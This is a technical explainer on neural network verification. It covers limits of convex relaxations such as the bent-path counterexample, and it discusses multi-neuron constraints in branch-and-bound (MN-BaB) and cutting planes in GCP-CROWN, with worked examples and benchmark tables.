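PRIMA's groups of three or four neurons recover only part of the correlation within a layer, and Mao and colleagues proved that larger groups cannot close the gap for every network. Even if a verifier computes the exact convex hull of every layer, its bounds are loose for some networks, and the error can be arbitrarily large. NP-hardness already makes it unlikely that a fast relaxation could be exact for every network, but these theorems hold even with unlimited computing time. They concern particular networks, whereas the result of Baader and colleagues on the maximum function covers every network that computes it.

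### Hulls over one layer or several

P1, the relaxation in the encoding theorem, takes the convex hull of one layer's graph at a time, over the region that the earlier constraints allow. Each affine map and each ReLU step counts as a separate layer. After the last layer, an LP finds the smallest and largest output.

Pr does the same for r adjacent layers at a time. Its constraints can link values up to r layers apart, and the groups of layers overlap because one starts at every layer. In a network with L layers, P_L covers the whole network in one hull, so its bounds are exact. Mao and colleagues classify k-ReLU and PRIMA as looser versions of P1. A method whose cutting planes can involve neurons from any layers is a looser version of P_L, so the limits on P1 do not apply to it.

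### A path with a bend

A network with a single input x between −1 and 1 is enough to defeat P1. Its first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x).

As x rises from −1 to 0, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0). As x rises further to 1, the point moves on to (2, 1). The true states therefore form a path with a bend at (1, 0). For some positive number T, the remaining layers compute

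y = 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value. Before the bend, u₂ = 0 and y = T − 2Tx, which is at least T because x is not positive. After the bend, y = 2Tx + 2T|x − 0.5|, which equals T until x = 0.5 and then rises. The true minimum is T, and the true maximum is 3T, at both ends of the path.

The convex hull of the path is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). It contains the midpoint of the path's ends, (1, 0.5), where y = 0. No input produces this point, because u₁ = 1 requires x = 0, which gives u₂ = 0. P1 includes the point and returns a lower bound of 0.

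Bounding neurons jointly does not improve the bound here, because the first layer has only one unstable neuron and its triangle already gives the hull. The ordinary triangle LP therefore also returns 0. The paper has another example with two inputs and two unstable neurons. The first layer of that network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), and P1 returns 0 although the true minimum is 1.

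### Why later layers cannot remove the false state

The constraints on each layer must be valid for every state in the region that P1 passes on to it. Since that region includes (1, 0.5), the later constraints must allow the values the network would compute from that state, which lead to y = 0. More generally, constraints on later layers never shrink the region allowed for an earlier layer (Lemma 3.1).

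Lemma 3.2 applies this to any split of a network into a first part f₁ and a remainder f₂. If X is the set of allowed inputs, P1's lower bound is at most the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁(X), and its upper bound is at least the maximum over that hull. P1's lower bound is therefore loose whenever the minimum of f₂ over the hull is lower than its minimum over f₁(X).

Theorem 3.3 follows from the bent path. For any convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, and any T, there is a ReLU network for which P1's lower bound is at least T too low. With several inputs, an affine layer first selects one coordinate and rescales it to run from −1 to 1. Reversing the sign of the output gives the same error in the upper bound.

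The error can be this large simply because T multiplies the output. Doubling T doubles the gap, but it also doubles the true range. P1 returns [0, 3T], which is 1.5 times as wide as the true range [T, 3T] for every T. To make the relative error large as well, Mao and colleagues use a different path, given by v₁ = ReLU(x) and v₂ = ReLU(1 − x), which runs from (0, 2) through (0, 1) to (1, 0). The function

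v₁(v₁ + v₂ − 1)

is zero along the whole path but equals 1/4 at (1/2, 1), the midpoint of its ends. (The paper prints v₂ as the first factor, which is not zero on the first part of the path.) A ReLU network can approximate any multiple of this function to within 1/2. The true output range then has a width of at most 1, while the range from P1 can be as wide as we like.

Lemma 3.1 assumes that the verifier builds its constraints in a single forward pass. Ehlers's method and PMNR also work backwards from the conditions a counterexample must meet, which is enough to get past the bent path in some cases. Suppose T = 1 and we want to prove that y > 0.5. A counterexample would need y ≤ 0.5, so |u₁ − 1|, which equals |x|, could be at most 0.25. Over this shorter range, the triangle for u₂ gives u₂ ≤ x/2 + 0.125, and the relaxed minimum of y rises to 0.75. This contradicts y ≤ 0.5, so no counterexample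 exists.

P1 can also be exact for this function if we change the network to clip its output to the true range, as in the encoding theorem. This raises the lower bound to T. On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues sketch a different proof of that theorem, in which every layer carries a copy of the input. The bent path shows that copying, unlike clipping, is not enough, because the path's first neuron already carries the input (u₁ = x + 1) and P1 still returns 0.

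### Hulls that span many layers

A constraint that links x directly to y could rule out y = 0. The bent-path network has five layers (three affine maps and two ReLU steps), so P5 bounds it exactly. However, hulls that span a fixed number of layers fail on some networks, and Theorem 4.2 shows that the same is true of hulls that span any fixed fraction α < 1 of the depth. If a network has L layers and r is αL rounded down (but at least 1), the error of Pr can again exceed any chosen T.

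The proof inserts identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between the two parts of the network. If the parts have L₁ and L₂ layers, a total depth of at least

(L₁ + L₂ + 1)/(1 − α)

leaves more identity layers than any one hull can span. (When α is very small, the depth must also be at least 1/α.) The bent-path network has two layers before the state (u₁, u₂) and three after it, which gives the following sizes.

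| Fraction α | Total layers | Identity layers | Layers in each hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 55 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 595 | 594 |

The false output y = 0 survives because an assignment that produces it satisfies all the constraints. In this assignment, every layer up to the last identity layer takes the average of its values for x = −1 and x = 1, so all the identity layers hold (1, 0.5). The remaining layers take the values that the network would compute from there, ending in y = 0. An average of two true states satisfies every linear constraint that both of them satisfy. No hull covers both the first and last parts of the network, so each one covers either averages of true states or a correct computation that starts from (1, 0.5), and its constraints hold in both cases.

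A practical verifier could first delete plain identity layers, which would make P5 exact again, but the theorem applies to the network as given. The only fraction that works for every network is 1, because P_L is always exact, but finding exact bounds this way is as hard as verification itself.

Mao and colleagues call their result a universal convex barrier. The poster's claim that convex relaxations cannot be complete "even with arbitrary computational resources" is too broad, because P_L is also a convex relaxation. The definitions also cover only linear constraints on the neurons' own values. Semidefinite relaxations add variables for products of those values, so the theorems do not directly apply to them.

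### Sigmoid and tanh

The argument about P1 needs a first part whose set of outputs is not convex and a second part whose minimum lies at a point in the convex hull of that set but not in the set itself. Networks with any continuous non-polynomial activation function can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, so they can approximate both parts closely enough that the relaxation error remains. Theorem J.3 therefore extends the result on P1 to sigmoid, tanh and other non-polynomial activations.

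Hulls over several layers need more care because a tanh layer cannot copy its input exactly. The proof replaces the identity layers with a chain of layers that preserves one midpoint. It starts with two true states whose midpoint is not a true state. An affine map sends every coordinate of the first state to −1 and every coordinate of the second to 1, so the midpoint goes to 0. Tanh turns these values into about −0.76, 0.76 and 0, which keeps the middle value halfway between the others. Another affine layer stretches them back to −1, 1 and 0, and the chain can repeat these steps as often as needed.

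Tanh is one-to-one and the affine maps in the chain are invertible, so a true state can never reach the missing midpoint, however long the chain is. Theorem J.7 uses this to prove the counterpart of Theorem 4.2 for continuous, non-polynomial, one-to-one activations that map the midpoint of some pair of inputs to the midpoint of their outputs. Sigmoid, tanh, arctangent and softsign meet these conditions.

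### Splitting the input into polytopes

P1 becomes exact if we split the inputs suitably and bound each part separately. Two parts are enough for the bent path. Inputs from −1 to 0 give the straight segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and inputs from 0 to 1 give the segment from (1, 0) to (2, 1). Each segment is its own convex hull, so the false state (1, 0.5) is no longer included, and P1 returns the exact minimum T on both parts.

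According to Proposition 5.3, P1 can give exact bounds for every ReLU network if the input set is first split into suitable convex polytopes. The image of each polytope must be convex after every affine layer that follows a ReLU step. P1 then adds no unreachable values, so the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound over all the polytopes are exact for the whole network. A finite number of polytopes is always enough, because the network is affine on any region where each ReLU stays active or stays inactive.

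The algorithm goes through the layers in order and splits a part whenever its image is no longer convex. Mao and colleagues present it only as an outline, because finding the pieces and merging redundant ones could take a lot of computation.

Splitting the input region does not make every relaxation exact. For max(x₁, x₂), computed as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) on the unit square, interval arithmetic does not give the exact maximum with any finite number of boxes. One of the boxes must contain a smaller box [p, 1] × [q, 1], with p and q below 1. On the smaller box, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 + (1 − p), which is greater than the true maximum of 1, and its bound on the larger box is at least as high.

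### How many parts are necessary?

To compare relaxations, Mao and colleagues define the partition complexity of a method as the largest number of subproblems it needs to solve to find the exact bounds of a given network. Their yardstick is the number of activation patterns, which are the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that occur over the input set. Proposition 5.6 states that

subproblems with a multi-neuron relaxation ≤ activation patterns ≤ subproblems with a single-neuron relaxation.

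The first inequality holds because any relaxation that is exact for stable neurons can use one subproblem per pattern. The argument for the second is that a single-neuron relaxation guarantees exact bounds only when a subproblem has no unstable neurons, so branch-and-bound must visit every pattern.

But a relaxation can be exact without that guarantee. A single ReLU with an input between −1 and 1 has two activation patterns, yet the triangle relaxation gives its exact output range, [0, 1], without splitting. The second inequality therefore holds only if branch-and-bound must keep splitting until every neuron is stable, even when its bounds are already exact.

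The proposition also does not show that multi-neuron relaxations always need fewer subproblems than single-neuron ones. If a network has no unstable neurons, either kind of relaxation solves the problem in one step. This is a counterexample to the paper's introduction, which describes the partition complexity of multi-neuron relaxations as strictly lower, and to the poster, which makes the same claim for every verification problem.

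An appendix gives an example in which the difference is exponential, using the network that finds the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 by adding one input at a time. Each comparison has one unstable neuron, so there are 2^(d−1) activation patterns. In the appendix, the neurons are split from first to last. Both cases after the first split still require finding the maximum of d − 1 values, so the number of cases doubles at every step. P1 needs only one subproblem because the image of the input box remains convex throughout, and its number of constraints grows only linearly with d.

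Splitting the neurons from last to first avoids this growth. If the last neuron is inactive, the output is the last input, whose largest value is 1, and the earlier neurons no longer matter. If the last neuron is active, the output is the maximum of the other d − 1 inputs, and we split the neuron before it. This gives only d cases. The verifier can confirm that each bound is exact by running the network on the input that the LP returns.

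| Inputs | Cases, first neuron first | Cases, last neuron first | Subproblems with P1 | Triangle LP's upper bound without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 512 | 10 | 1 | 3.79 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 20 | 1 | 5.58 |

The exponential difference is therefore a worst case that depends on the order of the splits. With a good order, P1 still needs the fewest subproblems, but the difference is only linear.

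Branch-and-bound usually does not need exact bounds, because it drops a case as soon as the bound proves the property. In the last column of the table, each additional input raises the triangle LP's upper bound on the maximum from M to M + 1/(M + 1). With ten inputs, this bound is enough to prove without any splitting that the output never exceeds 4, but proving that it never exceeds 1.1 would take more work.

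Partition complexity also doesn't measure how much computation each subproblem takes. Mao and colleagues acknowledge on the poster that fewer subproblems do not directly imply a shorter running time. De Palma and colleagues saw this in practice when extra tightening steps made branch-and-bound slower.

### Constructed networks and trained ones

The proofs construct networks on which P1 and its extensions fail, but they do not estimate the error on trained networks. As in these constructions, ReLU layers in practice often map their input region to a nonconvex set. The bounds become loose only if the later layers also take lower or higher values at false states than at any true state. How often this happens depends on the trained weights.

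In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured the best single-neuron relaxation on several dozen classifiers. Mao and colleagues do not attempt a similar study of P1. It would take far more computation, because the hull of a wide layer can have an enormous number of sides.

The poster and the paper presenting this work give practical advice that is hard to reconcile. According to the poster, the barrier is a reason not to give up speed for more precision than current methods offer. The paper instead recommends using efficient multi-neuron relaxations inside branch-and-bound and when training networks to be verifiable. The existence of networks on which a relaxation fails does not show which advice is right, because the relaxation can still save time on most others. PRIMA, for instance, is looser than P1 but certified more images than kPoly or OptC2V.

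## How are multi-neuron constraints combined with branch-and-bound?

In branch-and-bound, multi-neuron constraints tighten the bound on each subproblem, so the verifier splits fewer of them, but each bound takes longer to compute. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, tested this tradeoff with MN-BaB, a verifier that uses PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints during the search.

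### Tree size against time per subproblem

Each split replaces one subproblem with two. If every branch of the search must go d levels deep, the verifier bounds 2^(d+1) − 1 subproblems in total. Suppose a fast method takes 10 milliseconds per subproblem, while a tighter one takes 100 milliseconds but needs a quarter fewer levels.

| Levels, fast method | Subproblems | Time | Levels, tight method | Subproblems | Time |
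|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 0.3 s | 3 | 15 | 1.5 s |
| 12 | 8,191 | 82 s | 9 | 1,023 | 102 s |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 5.8 hours | 15 | 65,535 | 1.8 hours |

If a tighter bound removes s levels of branching, the search tree becomes about 2ˢ times smaller, so a bound that takes ten times as long to compute reduces the total running time once it removes four levels. The trees for easy properties have too few levels for this to help. Real search trees are uneven, but the tighter method still tends to be faster on hard properties.

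A longer time limit helps little with the hardest properties. *Solution aware vs global ReLU selection*, a 2025 conference paper, points out that the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of important variables, while the number a verifier can process grows only linearly with time. Doubling the time limit lets a verifier process just one more level of a full tree.

ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich research group that developed MN-BaB, argues in a blog post that joint constraints help most in large networks with many dependencies between neurons in the same layer.

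### Joint constraints without an LP solver

PRIMA passes its joint constraints to an LP solver, which runs on a CPU and is slow on large networks. MN-BaB instead builds them into bound propagation, which runs on a GPU. MN-BaB extends β-CROWN, which uses multipliers to enforce the conditions that splitting adds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that ordinary bound propagation cannot exploit these conditions because it bounds each neuron independently.

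MN-BaB works backwards from the output. At each ReLU layer, it does three things:

1. It adds every joint constraint, multiplied by a number γ ≥ 0.
2. It replaces each neuron's output by the neuron's upper or lower line, as usual, with an adjustable slope α for the lower line. If the search has already split the neuron, its output is exactly linear.
3. It adds every split condition, multiplied by a number β ≥ 0.

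The verifier writes each constraint as an expression that is zero or negative at every true state, so the lower bound remains valid, as in other dual methods.

Take the toy network with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs lie between −2 and 2. Its output is −y₁ − y₂, and the joint constraint is 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + 4. The first step turns the output into

−y₁ − y₂ + γ(2y₁ + 2y₂ − z₁ − z₂ − 4).

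With γ = 0, the triangles' upper lines give the bound of −6. Raising γ increases the bound to −6 + 4γ until γ = 1/2, where the terms in y₁ and y₂ cancel. The remaining expression, −(z₁ + z₂)/2 − 2, equals −x₁ − 2, which is never below −4, the true minimum.

The multiplier β matters even for a single neuron. Suppose the network is ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and the subproblem makes the neuron active by requiring x ≥ 0. The output is then x. Without β, the lower bound is the minimum of x over the original box, which is −1, even though the split excludes negative inputs. Adding −βx with β = 1 cancels the output and raises the bound to the exact minimum, 0.

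After the last backward step, the bound has the form a·x + c, where x is the network's input. Its minimum over the box with centre x₀ and radius ε is

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

MN-BaB improves α, β and γ by gradient ascent on this value, moving them back into their permitted ranges after each step. It also runs the network on the input where the linear bound is lowest. If the true margin there is negative, that input is a counterexample.

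The same procedure computes the pre-activation bounds of hidden neurons. Separate multipliers for each of these bounds would take too much memory, so neurons in the same layer share one set of multipliers for their lower bounds and another for their upper bounds. Sharing can loosen the bounds, but they remain valid.

MN-BaB is complete for ReLU networks. Once the search has split every unstable neuron, the network is affine and the subproblem is an LP, so the optimal β gives its exact minimum. The ReLU(x) example shows why splitting alone would not be enough. The joint constraints only help the search finish sooner and are not needed for completeness. MN-BaB also accepts sigmoid and tanh networks, but the completeness guarantee does not cover them.

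### What is computed once and what at every node

Mao and colleagues write that all existing branch-and-bound methods bound their subproblems with single-neuron relaxations. They cite MN-BaB in their appendix but describe it as applying multi-neuron relaxations before branch-and-bound.

MN-BaB uses the multipliers γ for the joint constraints throughout the search, which contradicts the general claim. For every subproblem, Ferrari and colleagues first compute a DeepPoly bound and then a refined bound that includes the joint constraints. Their estimate of how much computation a split requires also counts the joint constraints in every backward pass through a ReLU layer.

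MN-BaB may compute the constraints themselves "before branch-and-bound". The paper doesn't say whether it computes them only once, but its cost estimate has no term for recomputing them after a split. The developers' entry in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) adds that MN-BaB computes the constraints on the CPU, while the core bound propagation runs entirely on the GPU. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that MN-BaB reuses one set of constraints.

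Reusing constraints in subproblems is sound because a constraint that holds for all allowed inputs also holds for any subset of them. In the toy network's subproblem with z₁ ≥ 0, the triangle relaxation still gives a bound of −6. Here y₁ = z₁, so the original joint constraint becomes y₂ ≤ 2 − x₂, which raises the bound to −4. Recomputing the joint hull for this subproblem would give the same inequality. In a deeper network, a split in an early layer can shrink the region that later neurons occupy, so new constraints could be tighter than the old ones. But the verifier would have to compute new hulls for many groups of neurons at every node.

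After a split, MN-BaB recomputes the pre-activation bounds in later layers. It keeps the bounds in the split layer and earlier layers because it bounds each neuron using only constraints on earlier neurons.

Mao and colleagues' sentence is more accurate as a description of common practice. In March 2026, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* still described state-of-the-art verifiers as using one upper and one lower line per unstable neuron. But MN-BaB already does what Mao and colleagues suggest, which is to bound subproblems with efficient multi-neuron relaxations.

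### Choosing the next neuron to split

Bunel and colleagues' branching rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. A later rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons, then scores them more accurately. Both estimates assume DeepPoly-style bounds, so they ignore the effect of multi-neuron constraints.

Ferrari and colleagues designed Active Constraint Score branching (ACS) for MN-BaB. A positive γ normally means that the joint constraint tightens the bound, and the size of γ times a neuron's coefficient shows how sensitive the bound is to that neuron. For each neuron, ACS sums these products over all the joint constraints, separately for the neuron's input and output, and adds the absolute values of the two sums. In the toy network, γ = 1/2, each output has coefficient 2 and each pre-activation has coefficient −1, so both neurons score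 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The bounding step has already found every γ, so the scores need no extra backward pass.

Cost Adjusted Branching (CAB) divides a neuron's score by the estimated cost of splitting it. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, a split in the first layer means recomputing 400 bounds, a lower and an upper one for each neuron in the next two layers. A split in the second layer requires 200, and a split in the third requires none, apart from the bound on the output. If a layer has dᵢ neurons and one backward pass from it costs Cᵢ operations, the estimated cost of a split in layer k is

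2d_(k+1)·C_(k+1) + … + 2d_L·C_L,

where L is the last layer. This covers only the next step and ignores how the split affects the cost of the rest of the search. CAB works with any branching rule, including those for single-neuron relaxations.

Memory use also depends on which layer is split. On one network with six activation layers, MN-BaB processed from 4 to 100 subproblems at once, depending on the layer.

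### Results against other verifiers

Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with three verifiers. β-CROWN uses single-neuron relaxations inside branch-and-bound. OVAL also uses branch-and-bound, but with the tighter inequalities that De Palma and colleagues solve on a GPU. Each of these inequalities contains only one neuron's output. ERAN combines PRIMA with a partial MILP encoding.

The table gives the percentage of test images verified and the mean time per image. It covers the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, or the first 100 for the three ResNets (networks with skip connections). Both MN-BaB columns include cost adjustment. The last column gives an upper limit, based on attacks, on the percentage any verifier could prove. A dash means the tool did not support the network or failed to produce reliable results.

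| Network | Neurons | ε | ERAN | OVAL | β-CROWN | MN-BaB, BaBSR | MN-BaB, ACS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.12 | 73.2 (38 s) | 69.8 (26 s) | 71.6 (46 s) | 71.0 (21 s) | 70.3 (26 s) | 73.2 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 78.6 (6 s) | – | 77.7 (78 s) | 78.3 (21 s) | 77.2 (46 s) | 78.6 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.18 | 0.5 (142 s) | – | – | 19.2 (86 s) | 17.6 (91 s) | 37.3 |
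| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | 2/255 | 47.2 (54 s) | 46.2 (18 s) | 46.3 (18 s) | 46.1 (16 s) | 45.8 (18 s) | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 2/255 | 48.2 (128 s) | 50.6 (42 s) | 50.3 (55 s) | 49.4 (50 s) | 51.5 (37 s) | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-A | 10,340 | 1/255 | 45 (115 s) | – | 52 (263 s) | 48 (203 s) | 55 (171 s) | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-B | 10,340 | 1/255 | 66 (49 s) | – | 67 (106 s) | 65 (51 s) | 67 (38 s) | 71 |
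| CIFAR-10 ResNet8-A | 11,364 | 1/255 | 11 (362 s) | – | 18 (497 s) | 19 (391 s) | 23 (371 s) | 70 |

ERAN verifies the most images on MNIST ConvSmall, MNIST ConvBig and CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, and reaches the limit on the two MNIST networks. Branch-and-bound, with or without joint constraints, has no advantage where a MILP solver can finish. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that new verifiers need harder benchmarks, and they trained the three ResNets to serve as such benchmarks.

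The ResNets also give the fairest comparison with β-CROWN, because β-CROWN's results on the other networks come from its own publication. MN-BaB with ACS verifies three more images than β-CROWN on ResNet6-A, the same number on ResNet6-B and five more on ResNet8-A, and is faster on all three. The paper's headline gain of "up to 28%" is the relative increase from 18 to 23 images on ResNet8-A. On that network, 47 of the 100 images still have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

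Ferrari and colleagues also say that MN-BaB was fastest on all but one of the networks that ERAN had not largely solved. In their table, however, ERAN was faster on both ResNet6-A and ResNet8-A, although it verified far fewer images on those networks.

### How much the joint constraints contributed

ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B have the same architecture, but B had stronger adversarial training, which makes it easier to verify. Ferrari and colleagues switched parts of MN-BaB on and off for both networks, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. The table gives the number of images verified out of 100 and the mean time.

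| Branching rule | Joint constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branching | No | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| No branching | Yes | 39 (13 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| BaBSR | No | 42 (247 s) | 61 (78 s) |
| BaBSR with cost adjustment | No | 46 (219 s) | 63 (65 s) |
| FSB | Yes | 45 (240 s) | 64 (67 s) |
| BaBSR | Yes | 47 (213 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| BaBSR with cost adjustment | Yes | 48 (203 s) | 65 (51 s) |
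| ACS | Yes | 51 (186 s) | 65 (52 s) |
| ACS with cost adjustment | Yes | 55 (171 s) | 67 (38 s) |

Adding joint constraints while keeping the same branching rule verifies 2 to 5 more images on ResNet6-A and 2 more on ResNet6-B. Replacing BaBSR with ACS then verifies another 4 to 7 on ResNet6-A. At least on this network, joint constraints therefore help as much by guiding the choice of where to split as by tightening the bounds. ACS needs active joint constraints to work well, which may be why it does worse than BaBSR on the MNIST networks and CIFAR-10 ConvSmall.

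The effect on the size of the search is much larger. Ferrari and colleagues counted the subproblems needed to reach the same lower bound with and without joint constraints, excluding properties that needed no branching. Joint constraints reduced the number by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on both networks. ACS reduced the number by another factor of 10 to 100, but on ResNet6-A it needed fewer subproblems than BaBSR for only 75% of the properties.

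A search hundreds of times smaller verifies few extra images because a 100-fold reduction removes fewer than seven levels of a full tree, and a 1,000-fold reduction about ten. Slower bounds also offset part of this saving. Without branching, joint constraints raise the mean time on ResNet6-A from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds, a factor of 33. If every node slowed down by that much, the constraints would have to save five levels to keep the total time the same. The true slowdown per node is probably smaller, because the 13.2 seconds include computing the constraints.

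Mean times also understate the benefit, because an image that times out under both settings adds 600 seconds to each total. On individual hard properties, single-neuron constraints with BaBSR took up to 33 times as long as the full method. On easy ones, joint constraints and ACS made little difference.

### Later verifiers

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* tested its method, PMNR, with Marabou and used it only to supply the initial bounds. "Before branch-and-bound" therefore describes this design better than it describes MN-BaB.

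During branch-and-bound, *CLIP-and-Verify* (2025) reuses the verifier's existing linear constraints to cut away parts of the input region and tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. It does this without computing joint hulls or using an LP solver.

In the toy network, a verifier can prove that the output stays above −5 by cutting the input region, without a split or a joint constraint. The triangle lower bound on the output, −x₁ − 4, is already above −5 when x₁ is below 1, so any counterexample must have x₁ between 1 and 2. Over this smaller region, both pre-activations range from −1 to 4 instead of −4 to 4, and the new triangles give a lower bound of −4.8.

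*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives joint constraints on several neurons from subproblems that the verifier has already settled during the search, then uses them to tighten the bounds on the remaining subproblems. This is another branch-and-bound method that does not rely only on single-neuron relaxations.

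## How do general cutting planes tighten fast bound propagation?

MN-BaB takes its joint constraints from small groups of neurons within one layer. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every true network state satisfies and that removes part of the relaxation. It can link neurons from any layers and include the binary variables that mark each unstable ReLU as active or inactive in a MILP. GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a MILP solver, and BICCOS derives them from its own branch-and-bound search. Both methods are part of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

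### A cut across two layers

Cuts can remove errors that remain even when a verifier uses the exact hull of every layer. In the bent-path network of Mao and colleagues, the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the first hidden layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). With T = 1, the output is

y = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 0.5|.

The true minimum is 1, but the layer hulls allow the false state u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0.5, where y = 0.

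The four ReLUs that compute the absolute values include p = ReLU(u₁ − 1) and s = ReLU(0.5 − u₂). Since u₁ − 1 = x, p always equals u₂, although the two neurons are in different layers. The inequality p ≥ u₂ is therefore a valid cut. It removes the false state, where p = 0 and u₂ = 0.5. With the cut added, the LP gives

y ≥ 2p + 2s ≥ 2u₂ + 2(0.5 − u₂) = 1,

which is the exact minimum.

A cut only has to hold at states that some input produces, so it can exclude the false state, which every valid layerwise constraint must allow. In some deep networks, however, useful cuts must span almost the whole depth, because convex hulls over any fixed fraction of the layers can fail.

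### A cut on the binary variables

For an example with binary variables, we subtract 3 from both pre-activations of the toy network, so that z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 3 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 3. The inputs still lie between −2 and 2, so both pre-activations range from −7 to 1. The true minimum of the output −y₁ − y₂ is −1. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.5 at the input (2, 0), where it allows each neuron to output 0.75 instead of 0.

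The MILP for each neuron requires

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ a,  y ≤ z + 7(1 − a),

where a is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The first and last inequalities imply z ≥ −7(1 − a). Adding this up for both neurons gives z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7(a₁ + a₂) − 14. But z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 6, which is at most −2, so a₁ + a₂ is at most 12/7. Both variables are whole numbers, so we can round down:

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.

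This means that the two neurons are never active together. MILP solvers use similar rounding arguments to find classical cuts such as Gomory cuts.

The LP allows fractional values of a, and its false state at (2, 0) requires a₁ = a₂ = 0.75, which the cut rules out. Since y₁ ≤ a₁ and y₂ ≤ a₂, y₁ + y₂ is now at most 1, and the lower bound on the network's output rises to the exact value of −1.

### One multiplier for each cut

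Ordinary bound propagation cannot use this cut, because the triangle's upper line does not contain a. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended the method to any constraint of the form

Σ (h·z + g·y + q·a) ≤ d.

The sum runs over the hidden layers. For each layer, the vectors z, y and a contain the pre-activations, outputs and binary variables, and h, g and q are their coefficients in the cut.

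GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds β(left side − d) to the expression it is bounding. At each layer the cut involves, the backward pass adds βg to the coefficients of the outputs and βh to those of the pre-activations. β-CROWN's split conditions, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, and MN-BaB's joint constraints are special cases of these cuts.

The binary variables need one more step. Suppose an unstable neuron's output has the coefficient −c, with c > 0, so the verifier needs an upper bound on y. The MILP provides two, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). The verifier can combine them with any weights that add up to c. Without cuts, it chooses the weights for which a cancels, which gives the triangle's upper line. A cut adds the term βqa, so a now cancels when the second bound has weight

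(cu − βq)/(u − l),

as long as this lies between 0 and c. (The 2022 theorem prints a plus sign before the cut's term, but the minus sign follows from its own dual problem.)

In the shifted toy network, this weight is (1 − β)/8 for both neurons, so the lower bound on the output is −1.5 + β/2 for β between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the verifier uses only y₁ ≤ a₁ and y₂ ≤ a₂, and the bound reaches −1 without an LP solver.

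Like MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN tunes the multipliers and the slopes α by gradient ascent on a GPU. When all the multipliers are zero, it reduces to bound propagation without cuts.

### Taking cuts from a MILP solver

Zhang and colleagues noticed that a general MILP solver could sometimes quickly settle properties on which specialised verifiers timed out. The solver was slow to bound each subproblem, but its effective cuts meant it needed little branching. The researchers therefore used the commercial solver CPLEX only to generate cuts, with branching turned off.

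CPLEX runs on the CPU, with one process for each wrong class, while branch-and-bound runs on the GPU. At every iteration, the verifier adds any new cuts to its bounds without waiting for CPLEX, so a slow solver does not delay the search. CPLEX computes the cuts for the original problem, before any split, so they remain valid in every subproblem.

Unlike most verifiers, which start with the hardest subproblems, GCP-CROWN starts with those whose bounds are closest to a proof. It leaves the harder ones for later because the cuts tend to improve as CPLEX runs.

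The first test used the three CIFAR-10 networks that De Palma and colleagues had used to test Active Set, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour. Each cell gives the mean time, the share of timeouts and the mean number of branches. The first row gives results for a full MILP solver with pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN, a form of bound propagation with optimised slopes.

| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
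|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN and MILP | 336 s, 3%, 8,523 | 204 s, 0%, 2,030 | 77 s, 0%, 1,364 |
| β-CROWN | 118 s, 3%, 208,018 | 78 s, 2%, 116,913 | 5.7 s, 0%, 41 |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s, 0%, 2,581 | 3.0 s, 0%, 2,095 | 3.9 s, 0%, 111 |

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve all 300 properties. Its speed advantage on a typical property is smaller than the difference in mean times, because three timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second mean on the base network. β-CROWN averaged about 10 seconds on that network's other 97 properties.

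The gain was larger on oval21, a harder benchmark from the 2021 verification competition. PGD found counterexamples to 3 of its 30 properties. GCP-CROWN verified 23 of the other 27, while the best competition entries verified 11, the MILP baseline 15 and MN-BaB 10. On a benchmark of ResNets, GCP-CROWN verified 63 of 72 properties, compared with 58 for the 2021 version of α,β-CROWN and 46 for the MILP baseline.

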